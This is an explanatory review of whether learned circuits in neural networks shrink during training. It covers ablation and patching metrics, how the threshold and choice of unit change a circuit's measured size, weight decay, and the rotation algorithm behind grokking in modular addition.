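# Circuit compression in trained neural networks: whether learned circuits become smaller and more efficient during training

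## Circuits, ablation and the pressures acting during training

In circuit compression, the part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour shrinks during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the language model Pythia-1B learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects within the first 2% of its training. The set of neurons responsible for this at the subject word kept shrinking, though not steadily, from 555 just after the model had learned the skill to 31 by the end of training.

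A model that already gets its verbs right has no obvious use for a smaller mechanism, and Yao and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the mechanism shrinks. Two further questions are how general the effect is and whether a smaller circuit makes a network any better at handling new inputs or surviving damage. These questions belong to developmental interpretability, a young field that studies how mechanisms form and replace one another during training, whereas most earlier work examined the finished network. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the field to embryology.

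### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Pythia-1B has about a billion of them. The network's activations are the intermediate results, which it computes again for each input.

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. For each token, the transformer holds a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia-1B) called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and runs through every layer. Each component takes the current list as input and adds its output to it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Because the stream is a running sum, we can ask what one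 component added to it and what would happen without that contribution.

The components come in two kinds. Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", a head calculates how much weight to give each token so far, then adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there to the stream at "cabinet". The other kind, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. In the notation of *Failure by Interference* (2025), slightly simplified, an MLP block computes

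$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(r \cdot k_i)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $v_i$ is the direction in which the neuron changes the stream. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons each, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For the example above, logit("are") minus logit("is") equals log(*p*(are)/*p*(is)). This difference is positive when the model gives the correct verb the higher probability,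 and it is a convenient scale for measuring a component's effect.

### Circuits and how ablation tests them

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. It defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) adds that it should be the smallest such subgraph. Researchers must also choose the units, which can be whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). A working definition that covers all these cases is a subset of a network's components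 and connections that suffices, by a stated test, to produce a given behaviour.

Researchers nearly always test whether a component belongs to a circuit by some form of ablation, which means replacing the component's activation and measuring how the output changes. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key to the cabinet" by "is". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both phrases, so a model that copied its number would get the first one wrong. To get it right, the model has to carry information about the subject from the second word to the last. To test whether a particular attention head does this, a researcher runs the model on the plural phrase, replaces that head's activation at "cabinet", lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the logits of "are" and "is" with their original values.

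The result depends on what she replaces the head's output with. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues object that it is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the head's usual average output. They instead substitute the head's average over many sentences, which removes whatever varies between the sentences (here, singular or plural) and keeps what they have in common. A third option is to insert the same head's activation on the singular twin, which gives the network wrong information, whereas the average gives it none. Conmy and colleagues prefer this kind of swap, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push a network into states that no real input would produce. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that there is no single correct ablation and that different ones pick out different best circuits. Readers therefore need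 to know which ablation produced a count of components before they can interpret it.

Three ratios turn such experiments into scores. Let $G$ be the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's, averaged over many sentences like the plural one, and let $G_{\text{twin}}$ be the same average over their singular twins. Suppose, as an invented example, that $G = 3$ and $G_{\text{twin}} = -3$.

Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is out of action:

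$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{G_{\text{circuit only}}}{G}$$

If the circuit alone still gives a difference of 2.4, its faithfulness is 80%. Tigges and colleagues use 80% as their threshold and look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least that share of the whole model's performance.

Necessity reverses the experiment. The researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the network alone, and asks how much of the behaviour has gone:

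$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{G}$$

A fall from 3 to 0.6 gives a necessity of 80%. For sufficiency she replaces only the circuit's activations with those from the twin sentence, and asks how far this moves the verdict towards the one the network would reach if it had actually read the twin:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{circuit swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{twin}}}$$

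If the swap takes the difference from 3 to −1.8, that is 4.8 out of a possible 6, or 80% again.

Yao and colleagues use the last two measures. They do not use faithfulness because it requires ablating everything outside the circuit, which is hard to define when the candidate circuit is a single head. The measures can also give different results. If a network has a spare head that takes over when the usual one fails, ablating the usual head has little effect, so it scores low on necessity even though the network normally relies on it. Wang and colleagues found such spare heads. Faithfulness is informative only when the circuit must also be small, because the entire network is perfectly faithful.

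### What could make a circuit shrink

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss. For a language model, the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and each step moves the weights against the gradient. This loss has no term for the number of components the model uses. It still falls after the model has chosen the right verb, for example when the probability of "are" rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Training can therefore keep changing the circuit behind a behaviour after accuracy has stopped improving.

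Most training adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, give the rule as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $f_t$ for the loss on the current batch of data, $\alpha$ for the learning rate (the size of the step) and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks exponentially towards zero, so only weights that keep lowering the loss hold their size. In practice the shrinking is slow. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes a coefficient of 0.1 as the usual setting in its experiments with a language model of 410 million parameters, and common software multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, an idle weight would need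 about 23,000 steps to lose half its size.

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that this equivalence fails for Adam, the family of optimisers behind most language models, which rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. Adam rescales the L2 penalty's contribution too, so the penalty has much less effect on weights with large gradients. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately and shrinks all weights at the same rate.

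Weight decay doesn't explicitly penalise the size of a circuit, but it can favour solutions with few active neurons. For individual weights, its squared penalty favours spreading an effect out, since one weight of 1 has a squared size of 1, while two weights of 0.5 have a total of only 0.5. This advantage disappears for whole neurons, which have both input and output weights. If a neuron's input weights have length $a$ and its output weights length $b$, its contribution scales with $ab$, and training can increase one length and decrease the other without changing what the neuron does. For a fixed contribution, the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is smallest when the lengths are equal, where it is exactly $ab$. The penalty is then proportional to the contribution rather than to its square, so dividing the contribution among several neurons no longer reduces it. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*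 (2023) works this out and shows that weight decay becomes equivalent to a penalty known for producing solutions with few active neurons. The proof needs an activation function whose output scales in proportion to its input. Pythia's activation function, GELU, does so only roughly, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, targets sparsity more directly. L2's pull on a weight is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks, while L1's pull stays constant. As a result, L1 sets some weights exactly to zero where L2 only brings them close, as *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) notes. The L0 penalty is more direct still because it penalizes the number of non-zero weights, but that number jumps when a weight reaches zero and so has no usable gradient.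 *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) gets around this by attaching random on-off gates to the weights and training the gates' probabilities. Both penalties act on weights, whereas a circuit's size is measured in heads, neurons or edges, though a neuron does drop out if all its weights are zero. Ordinary language-model pretraining uses neither penalty, so any shrinking of circuits there would be a by-product of something else.

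Gradient noise is one possible pressure towards smaller circuits. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) argues that this noise draws networks towards configurations that gradient descent cannot leave once it has reached them. A neuron whose input and output weights are all zero can be in such a configuration, because no gradient reaches it. Two neurons with identical weights are another example, because they receive identical updates and behave as one from then on. The effect of the noise is similar to what happens when a quantity fluctuates in proportion to its own size: a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of it, and many such rounds shrink it further. Whether noise has this effect in a network depends on how strongly the loss gradient opposes it. Larger batches reduce the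 noise, and the Pythia models used unusually large ones for their size, about two million tokens per step, so noise may be a weaker force there than in other small models.

Competition for limited capacity is the vaguest of the candidate pressures. A residual stream of 2,048 numbers has to serve every kind of text the model processes, and Kendiukhov describes how single neurons come to respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that contributes only slightly to subject-verb agreement may lower the loss more by doing something else, in which case the gradient from other text would gradually repurpose it. This pressure would arise from applying one loss to many tasks in a fixed space, not from an explicit rule in the training procedure. It needn't always make circuits smaller, since competition could also spread a behaviour over more neurons.

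### Grokking and the public checkpoints

Much of the thinking about these pressures comes from a toy problem called modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face, for example, 9 plus 5 makes 2. A researcher trains a small network on part of the table of sums and holds back the rest. The network soon gets the training sums right but fails on the others. After much more training with no visible progress, it starts to get the held-back sums right too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a transformer with a single attention layer and 512 neurons, on a version of the problem small enough to check every possible input. Language models learn under different conditions. The standard Pythia models saw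 about 300 billion tokens of a 334-billion-token collection, less than one full pass, so they never had a short, fixed list of examples to fit long before generalising. Explanations of grokking therefore still need to be tested on these models.

Studying how circuits change during training requires checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and few developers release them. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released a suite of models built for such studies, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the original text collection and one on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models of a version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, bunched at the start (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and then saved every thousand steps to 143,000. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der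 Wal and colleagues added 45 runs, giving ten random seeds at each of five sizes, so researchers can check whether a pattern recurs across runs. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a newer family. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with all their intermediate checkpoints, data and code. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly twenty times Pythia's total. Some work, such as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), uses both families. Pythia's data mix stays the same throughout training, but Olmo 3 switches to specially chosen data, including mathematics and code, near the end of its base training, so a circuit that changes late in an Olmo 3 run may be responding to the new material.

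## What it means for a circuit to be smaller, and how size is measured

Researchers can test whether a circuit shrinks during training by finding it in a series of checkpoints and comparing its size. The result depends on what they measure, because "compression" can refer to at least five quantities, and any of them can fall while another stays the same.

### Five meanings of compression

The most literal measure of a circuit's size is the number of components in the smallest circuit found that passes a stated test. Another measure is parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit that produces the same output with a smaller norm has become more efficient, even if it still has all its components. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a network to within a stated loss of performance. The local learning coefficient is closely related, and reflects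 how precisely the weights must be specified. Networks also differ in how much information their activations keep about the input, which is central to the information bottleneck theory of learning. A network can also reuse components, so that one component serves several tasks, or several inputs within one task.

Weight decay can lower both a circuit's size and the norm of its weights, but either can fall without the other. When an activation function scales in proportion to its input, rebalancing a neuron's input and output weights from, for example, lengths 4 and 1 to 2 and 2 cuts the sum of their squares from 17 to 8 without removing the neuron. Two balanced neurons that detect the same thing can also be merged into one balanced neuron with the same combined effect, which halves the neuron count but leaves the norm unchanged.

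Removing neurons may barely shorten a circuit's description. If 100 neurons have identical weights, one neuron with output weights 100 times as large can replace them, but this saves only the seven bits or so needed to specify "100 copies". The description can also shrink while the number of neurons stays the same. If a network still works after its weights are rounded from 16 bits to 4, its description is a quarter as long. A set of weights with a smaller norm can also have a longer description. A million weights all equal to 1 have a norm of 1,000 and a one-line description, while a million unrelated weights of about 0.01 have a norm of only 10, but a description has to list every one that matters.

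The amount of information in a circuit's activations is a separate measure from its neuron count and the length of its description. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, whether a subject is singular or plural is one bit of information, and it remains one bit when 31 neurons carry it instead of 555. Information can also fall while the number of neurons stays the same. A neuron that once distinguished 16 equally likely inputs might later distinguish only the upper half from the lower half, which reduces its information about the input from four bits to one. A network can also need a long description even when its activations carry little information. For example, a network that has memorised a random yes or no for each of a million inputs may keep just one bit in its final activation, but its weights have to store about a million bits.

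Circuits can reuse more of the same components without getting smaller. Suppose two tasks have circuits of ten components each, with none in common. If the circuits later share eight, the network uses 12 components for both tasks instead of 20, but each circuit still has ten. Circuits can also shrink while sharing less, for example by going from ten components each with five in common to five each with none in common.

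### From scores to a count

Circuit size is the quantity that most needs a measuring procedure, because nobody can test every possible circuit. The neurons of Pythia-1B alone have 2 to the power of 131,072 subsets. Researchers usually score each component on its own, rank the components by score, and add them from the top until the set passes a threshold. Yao and colleagues define their neuron count this way:

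$$k_{50} = \min\{\,k : \min(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k), \mathrm{Suff}(C_k)) \ge 50\%\,\}$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked neurons, and Nec and Suff stand for necessity and sufficiency. Testing every $k$ would take too long, so circuit sizes are interpolated from tests at powers of two. The figure of 555 neurons early in training is therefore an estimate between 512 and 1,024, and the final figure of 31 is an estimate between 16 and 32.

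The most direct score comes from activation patching, another name for the twin-sentence swap. A component's score is how far the swap moves the logit difference. Each component needs a separate run, which takes a lot of compute when the components are edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers use most. This 2019 OpenAI model has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

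Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original prompt $x$ and on its altered twin $x'$, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss here is just the logit difference with its sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once.

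The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has at the original prompt, which can go badly wrong. Suppose a component's output $z$ adds $z$ to the logit difference up to a maximum of 1, and that $z$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the twin. Swapping it lowers the logit difference by 1. But at $z=3$ the effect has already levelled off, so the gradient is zero and so is the score. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), averages the gradient at $m$ points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode their tokens:

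$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With five points, and assuming that $z$ changes linearly with the blend, the estimated drop in the example is 0.6. More points bring the estimate closer to 1. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that plain edge attribution patching gave completely unfaithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, so a researcher who relied on it would have reported a very large circuit. This happened partly because the method underestimated the importance of the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

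Yao and colleagues use another gradient method, relevance patching (RelP). It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient. The gradient is computed as if the model's nonlinear steps were fixed at their current values, which makes it less noisy. They use the scores only to pick candidates, and then test the top-ranked neurons by intervention.

Learned masks do without a ranking. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights and give each edge from $j$ to $i$ a trainable dial $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives

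$$\sum_{j} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together. One part of the objective keeps the output close to the full model's, and an L0 penalty pushes dials to zero. At the end, each dial is rounded to on or off. Because the dials train jointly, the method can take account of edges that matter only in combination.

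These methods give different circuit sizes for the same behaviour in the same model. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a prompt like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" should continue with "Anna". On a version with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that matched the faithfulness of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. The methods also select different components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on five models and six tasks. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

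### The threshold can decide the answer

Suppose, to keep things simple, that contributions add up. Early in training ten components carry 10% of a behaviour each. Later, one component carries 50% and fifty others carry 1% each. The smallest passing circuit is then:

| Threshold | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 55% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 31 |
| 100% | 10 | 51 |

The circuit has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size at the 50% threshold but nearly quadrupled at the 80% threshold. This is because the most important components now account for more of the behaviour, while the rest is spread across more components.

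In real models too, a circuit's measured size depends on the chosen threshold. When Yao and colleagues repeated their count at 30% and 70%, the sets still mostly shrank, but at 70% Pythia-1B's set grew again at the last checkpoint. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from GPT-2 after training. A circuit of three edges produces the right name in 86.7% of indirect-object prompts, and one of 11 edges does so in over 90%, but the circuits found with 100% accuracy have more than a thousand edges.

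The percentage itself also depends on where zero is. In the earlier invented example, the full model had a logit difference of 3, its twin −3 and the circuit alone 2.4, so simple division gave a faithfulness of 80%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, first subtract the score of an empty circuit:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

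Here $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$ or the empty circuit $\varnothing$. If the ablation uses the twin's activations, the empty circuit has a logit difference of −3, and the same circuit scores 5.4 out of 6, or 90%. It would therefore pass an 85% threshold under this formula but not under the other.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve. The whole curve is more useful than its area for questions about training. If the later checkpoint's curve is higher at every size, the circuit has shrunk at every threshold. If the curves cross, as in the invented example, whether the circuit has shrunk depends on the threshold, which the area doesn't show.

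Even when edges do contribute, the effect of removing several isn't always the sum of the effects of removing each one. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three edges from the otherwise intact GPT-2, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A method that tests one edge at a time would therefore score all three near zero.

### Ablations, units and prompts

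The choice of ablation can change the edge count as much as the threshold does. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues that works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal shifts the model's predictions by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges when ACDC replaced the activations on dropped edges with those from another prompt, and 2,195 edges when it replaced them with zeros.

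Replacing an edge's activation with zeros removes all the information it carries, including information that is the same in every prompt, so the circuit has to include the components that handle that information too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in the activation from another input changes nothing, and the edge can be left out. Zeros remove the positions and make the edge essential, so the two methods give different circuits, each correct for a slightly different task.

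A circuit's measured size also depends on whether researchers put corrupted activations into a normal run or restore normal activations in a corrupted one. If several components must all work for the behaviour to appear, corrupting any of them breaks it, but restoring one does nothing unless it is the last in the sequence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that in this case, the first procedure finds the entire circuit and the second finds only the output component.

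The measured size of a circuit also depends heavily on the unit counted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they counted neuron activations, the $m_i$ in the formula for an MLP block, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. Circuits in earlier work, which counted the coordinates of the block's output, were about 100 times larger. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages neurons to specialise, while a single neuron's output spreads over many coordinates.

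A popular alternative is to count features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Feature circuits looked smaller than neuron circuits when Arora and colleagues ranked both with integrated gradients, but ranking them with RelP closed the gap. Features also complicate studies of training because each checkpoint may need its own dictionary, so a change in circuit size could come from the dictionary rather than the model.

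Measuring a circuit in coarse units can hide shrinkage. If a behaviour goes from using 500 neurons in ten MLP blocks to 30 neurons in the same ten blocks, the block count stays at ten. Li and Subramani's models have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a weighted edge count that puts different units on one scale. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and each of the $d$ coordinates of its output counts as $1/d$ of those edges. This makes sizes comparable, but it can't recover detail that a coarse search missed.

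The circuit found also depends on the prompts. As Mueller and colleagues point out, the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name, rather than above the other person's name in the sentence. Even irrelevant details have an effect, since Chen and colleagues got different circuits from edge attribution patching when they changed only the names. Circuits can also transfer badly between versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit for prompts with two people that had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. The circuit was poor even on the two-person prompts, so the result reflects the search for circuits as much as the model.

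### Several circuits for one behaviour

A deeper problem is that a network may contain many circuits that pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to test every possible circuit. They trained one with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that got every answer right.

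Each perfect circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of which logic gates its neurons could be computing, for a total of 45,543. A second analysis worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

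As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that competition for capacity reduces the possible explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits.

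Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't identify a unique explanation, because it failed to do so in their experiments. This matters less for a claim about size, because the smallest size is a definite number even if several circuits tie for it. But nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so a search returns one of many and may miss a smaller one.

Chen and colleagues show that circuits for the same task can have few edges in common. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty on every edge in that circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Over 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

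Part of this variety arises because the test is easy to pass, since the right name only has to outrank the other one. When Chen and colleagues used learned masks and required a match to the model's full output distribution, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.34, compared with 0.064 when they required only success on the task. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit to be relatively unique if it is both faithful and complete, meaning that it leaves out no important component. Chen and colleagues' pair challenges that view because both circuits also passed a completeness test, in which the model did no better than guessing without either one.

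The number of alternative circuits also seems to depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. If confidence rises during training, the number of alternative circuits could change between checkpoints, and so could the odds that a search finds a small one.

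### What has to stay fixed

To show convincingly that a circuit shrank, researchers need to compare checkpoints using the same prompts and altered prompts, the same units and token positions, and the same ablation, scoring method and search. The behaviour also needs to be about equally strong at each checkpoint, because the same fraction of the logit difference is a larger amount when the behaviour is stronger. Yao and colleagues meet this second condition fairly well, since Pythia-1B's average difference, in log probabilities, was 3.21 at step 2,000 and 3.48 at the end of training. They leave out the scores of individual heads for the earliest checkpoints because the difference there is close to zero, which makes the ratios unstable.

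The measurement also has to cover enough of the network, because a falling count in one place could mean that the computation has moved elsewhere. Yao and colleagues count neurons at the subject word, and they suspect that the rebound at the 70% threshold occurs because the final circuit relies more on neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb.

A useful check is to fix a circuit's size and measure how much it can do. Yao and colleagues took the top 16 neurons from a pool of 1,024 high-ranking ones and measured how much of the pool's contribution to necessity they recovered, over and above the attention heads. The share was 12% at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training. A different rule for computing the gradients gave 11% and 55%, so the trend doesn't depend on that choice.

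A harder problem is that many circuits can be equally good. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, which suggests that one circuit was shrinking and that the search wasn't jumping between unrelated ones. But about 30 neurons might already have sufficed at step 2,000, and the ranking might have failed to put them at the top. Learning masks on the early checkpoint, with a penalty on circuit size, would test this by searching for small circuits directly.

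## How small networks replace one circuit with a smaller one

When a search finds a smaller circuit at a later checkpoint of a language model, that circuit may already have existed at earlier checkpoints. Researchers can rule this out more easily in small networks trained on mathematical problems, because they can work out the algorithm from the final weights and then trace it back through training.

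The best-known case is modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The training set was about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each step used all of them, so one step was one epoch. The weight decay coefficient was 1, ten times the common setting of 0.1 for language models. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone halves a weight in about 700 steps, so a circuit that stops being useful fades quickly.

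### Adding by rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding $b$ to $a$ then means moving $b$ places on from $a$. Moving past 112 leads back to 0, so the result is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by 113. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency $k$. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores this position as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

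Call the angles of the two inputs $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The network has them only as sines and cosines, so it adds them by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The attention heads and neurons compute these products. The output weights then give every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$, a score:

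$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

For each $c$, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed numbers, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 is almost a full turn away from the right one and scores 0.998. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the scores from several frequencies are added, only the right answer has a high total. The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and four runs with other random seeds used three or four.

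Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablating frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, because the part outside the circuit was slightly harmful noise.

This circuit is small only in the number of frequencies it uses. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency, so most of the network still took part in the computation. Someone counting neurons might therefore have missed the simplification.

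### The new circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Because the rotation algorithm uses only a few frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure it separately from whatever else the network was doing. A Fourier transform rewrites the table of logits for all pairs $(a,b)$ as a sum of waves. Let $\ell$ be the full logits, $\ell_{\text{key}}$ the part made of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies, and $\ell_0$ the constant part. Then

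$$\text{restricted loss} = L(\ell_0 + \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = L_{\text{train}}(\ell - \ell_{\text{key}})$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training pairs. Restricted loss measures how well the rotation algorithm works alone. Excluded loss measures how well the network does on its training sums without that algorithm. A list of memorised answers should be spread over all the waves, so removing a few of them should barely damage it.

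The two losses divide the training run into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Clean-up (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the training and test curves barely change. But excluded loss rises, which means that the network's answers to the training sums depend more and more on the rotation algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on unseen sums improved before the full network generalised. The generalising circuit therefore existed well before test accuracy rose, while the remains of the memorising circuit still added noise to the network's answers.

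The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during clean-up. The weights also became concentrated on fewer frequencies, slowly at first and then quickly during clean-up. Both changes are consistent with weight decay removing the memorising circuit once the network no longer needs it. In the same setup without weight decay or any other regulariser, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose, so the rotation circuit apparently didn't form. Other networks, however, have grokked without weight decay.

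The key frequencies used in these measures come from the finished network, so the two losses track the circuit that survived. They would miss a competing circuit that grew at other frequencies and then faded.

Replacement also requires the network to have learned an earlier circuit. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 60% or more of all pairs, it generalised straight away and still ended up with the rotation algorithm.

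### How many frequencies survive

The number of frequencies in the final circuit depends on the training procedure as well as the task. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Networks trained with 20% dropout ended up with eight or nine key frequencies, and those trained with 50% dropout had five to seven. These circuits may have stayed larger because a network that regularly loses random neurons needs some redundancy.

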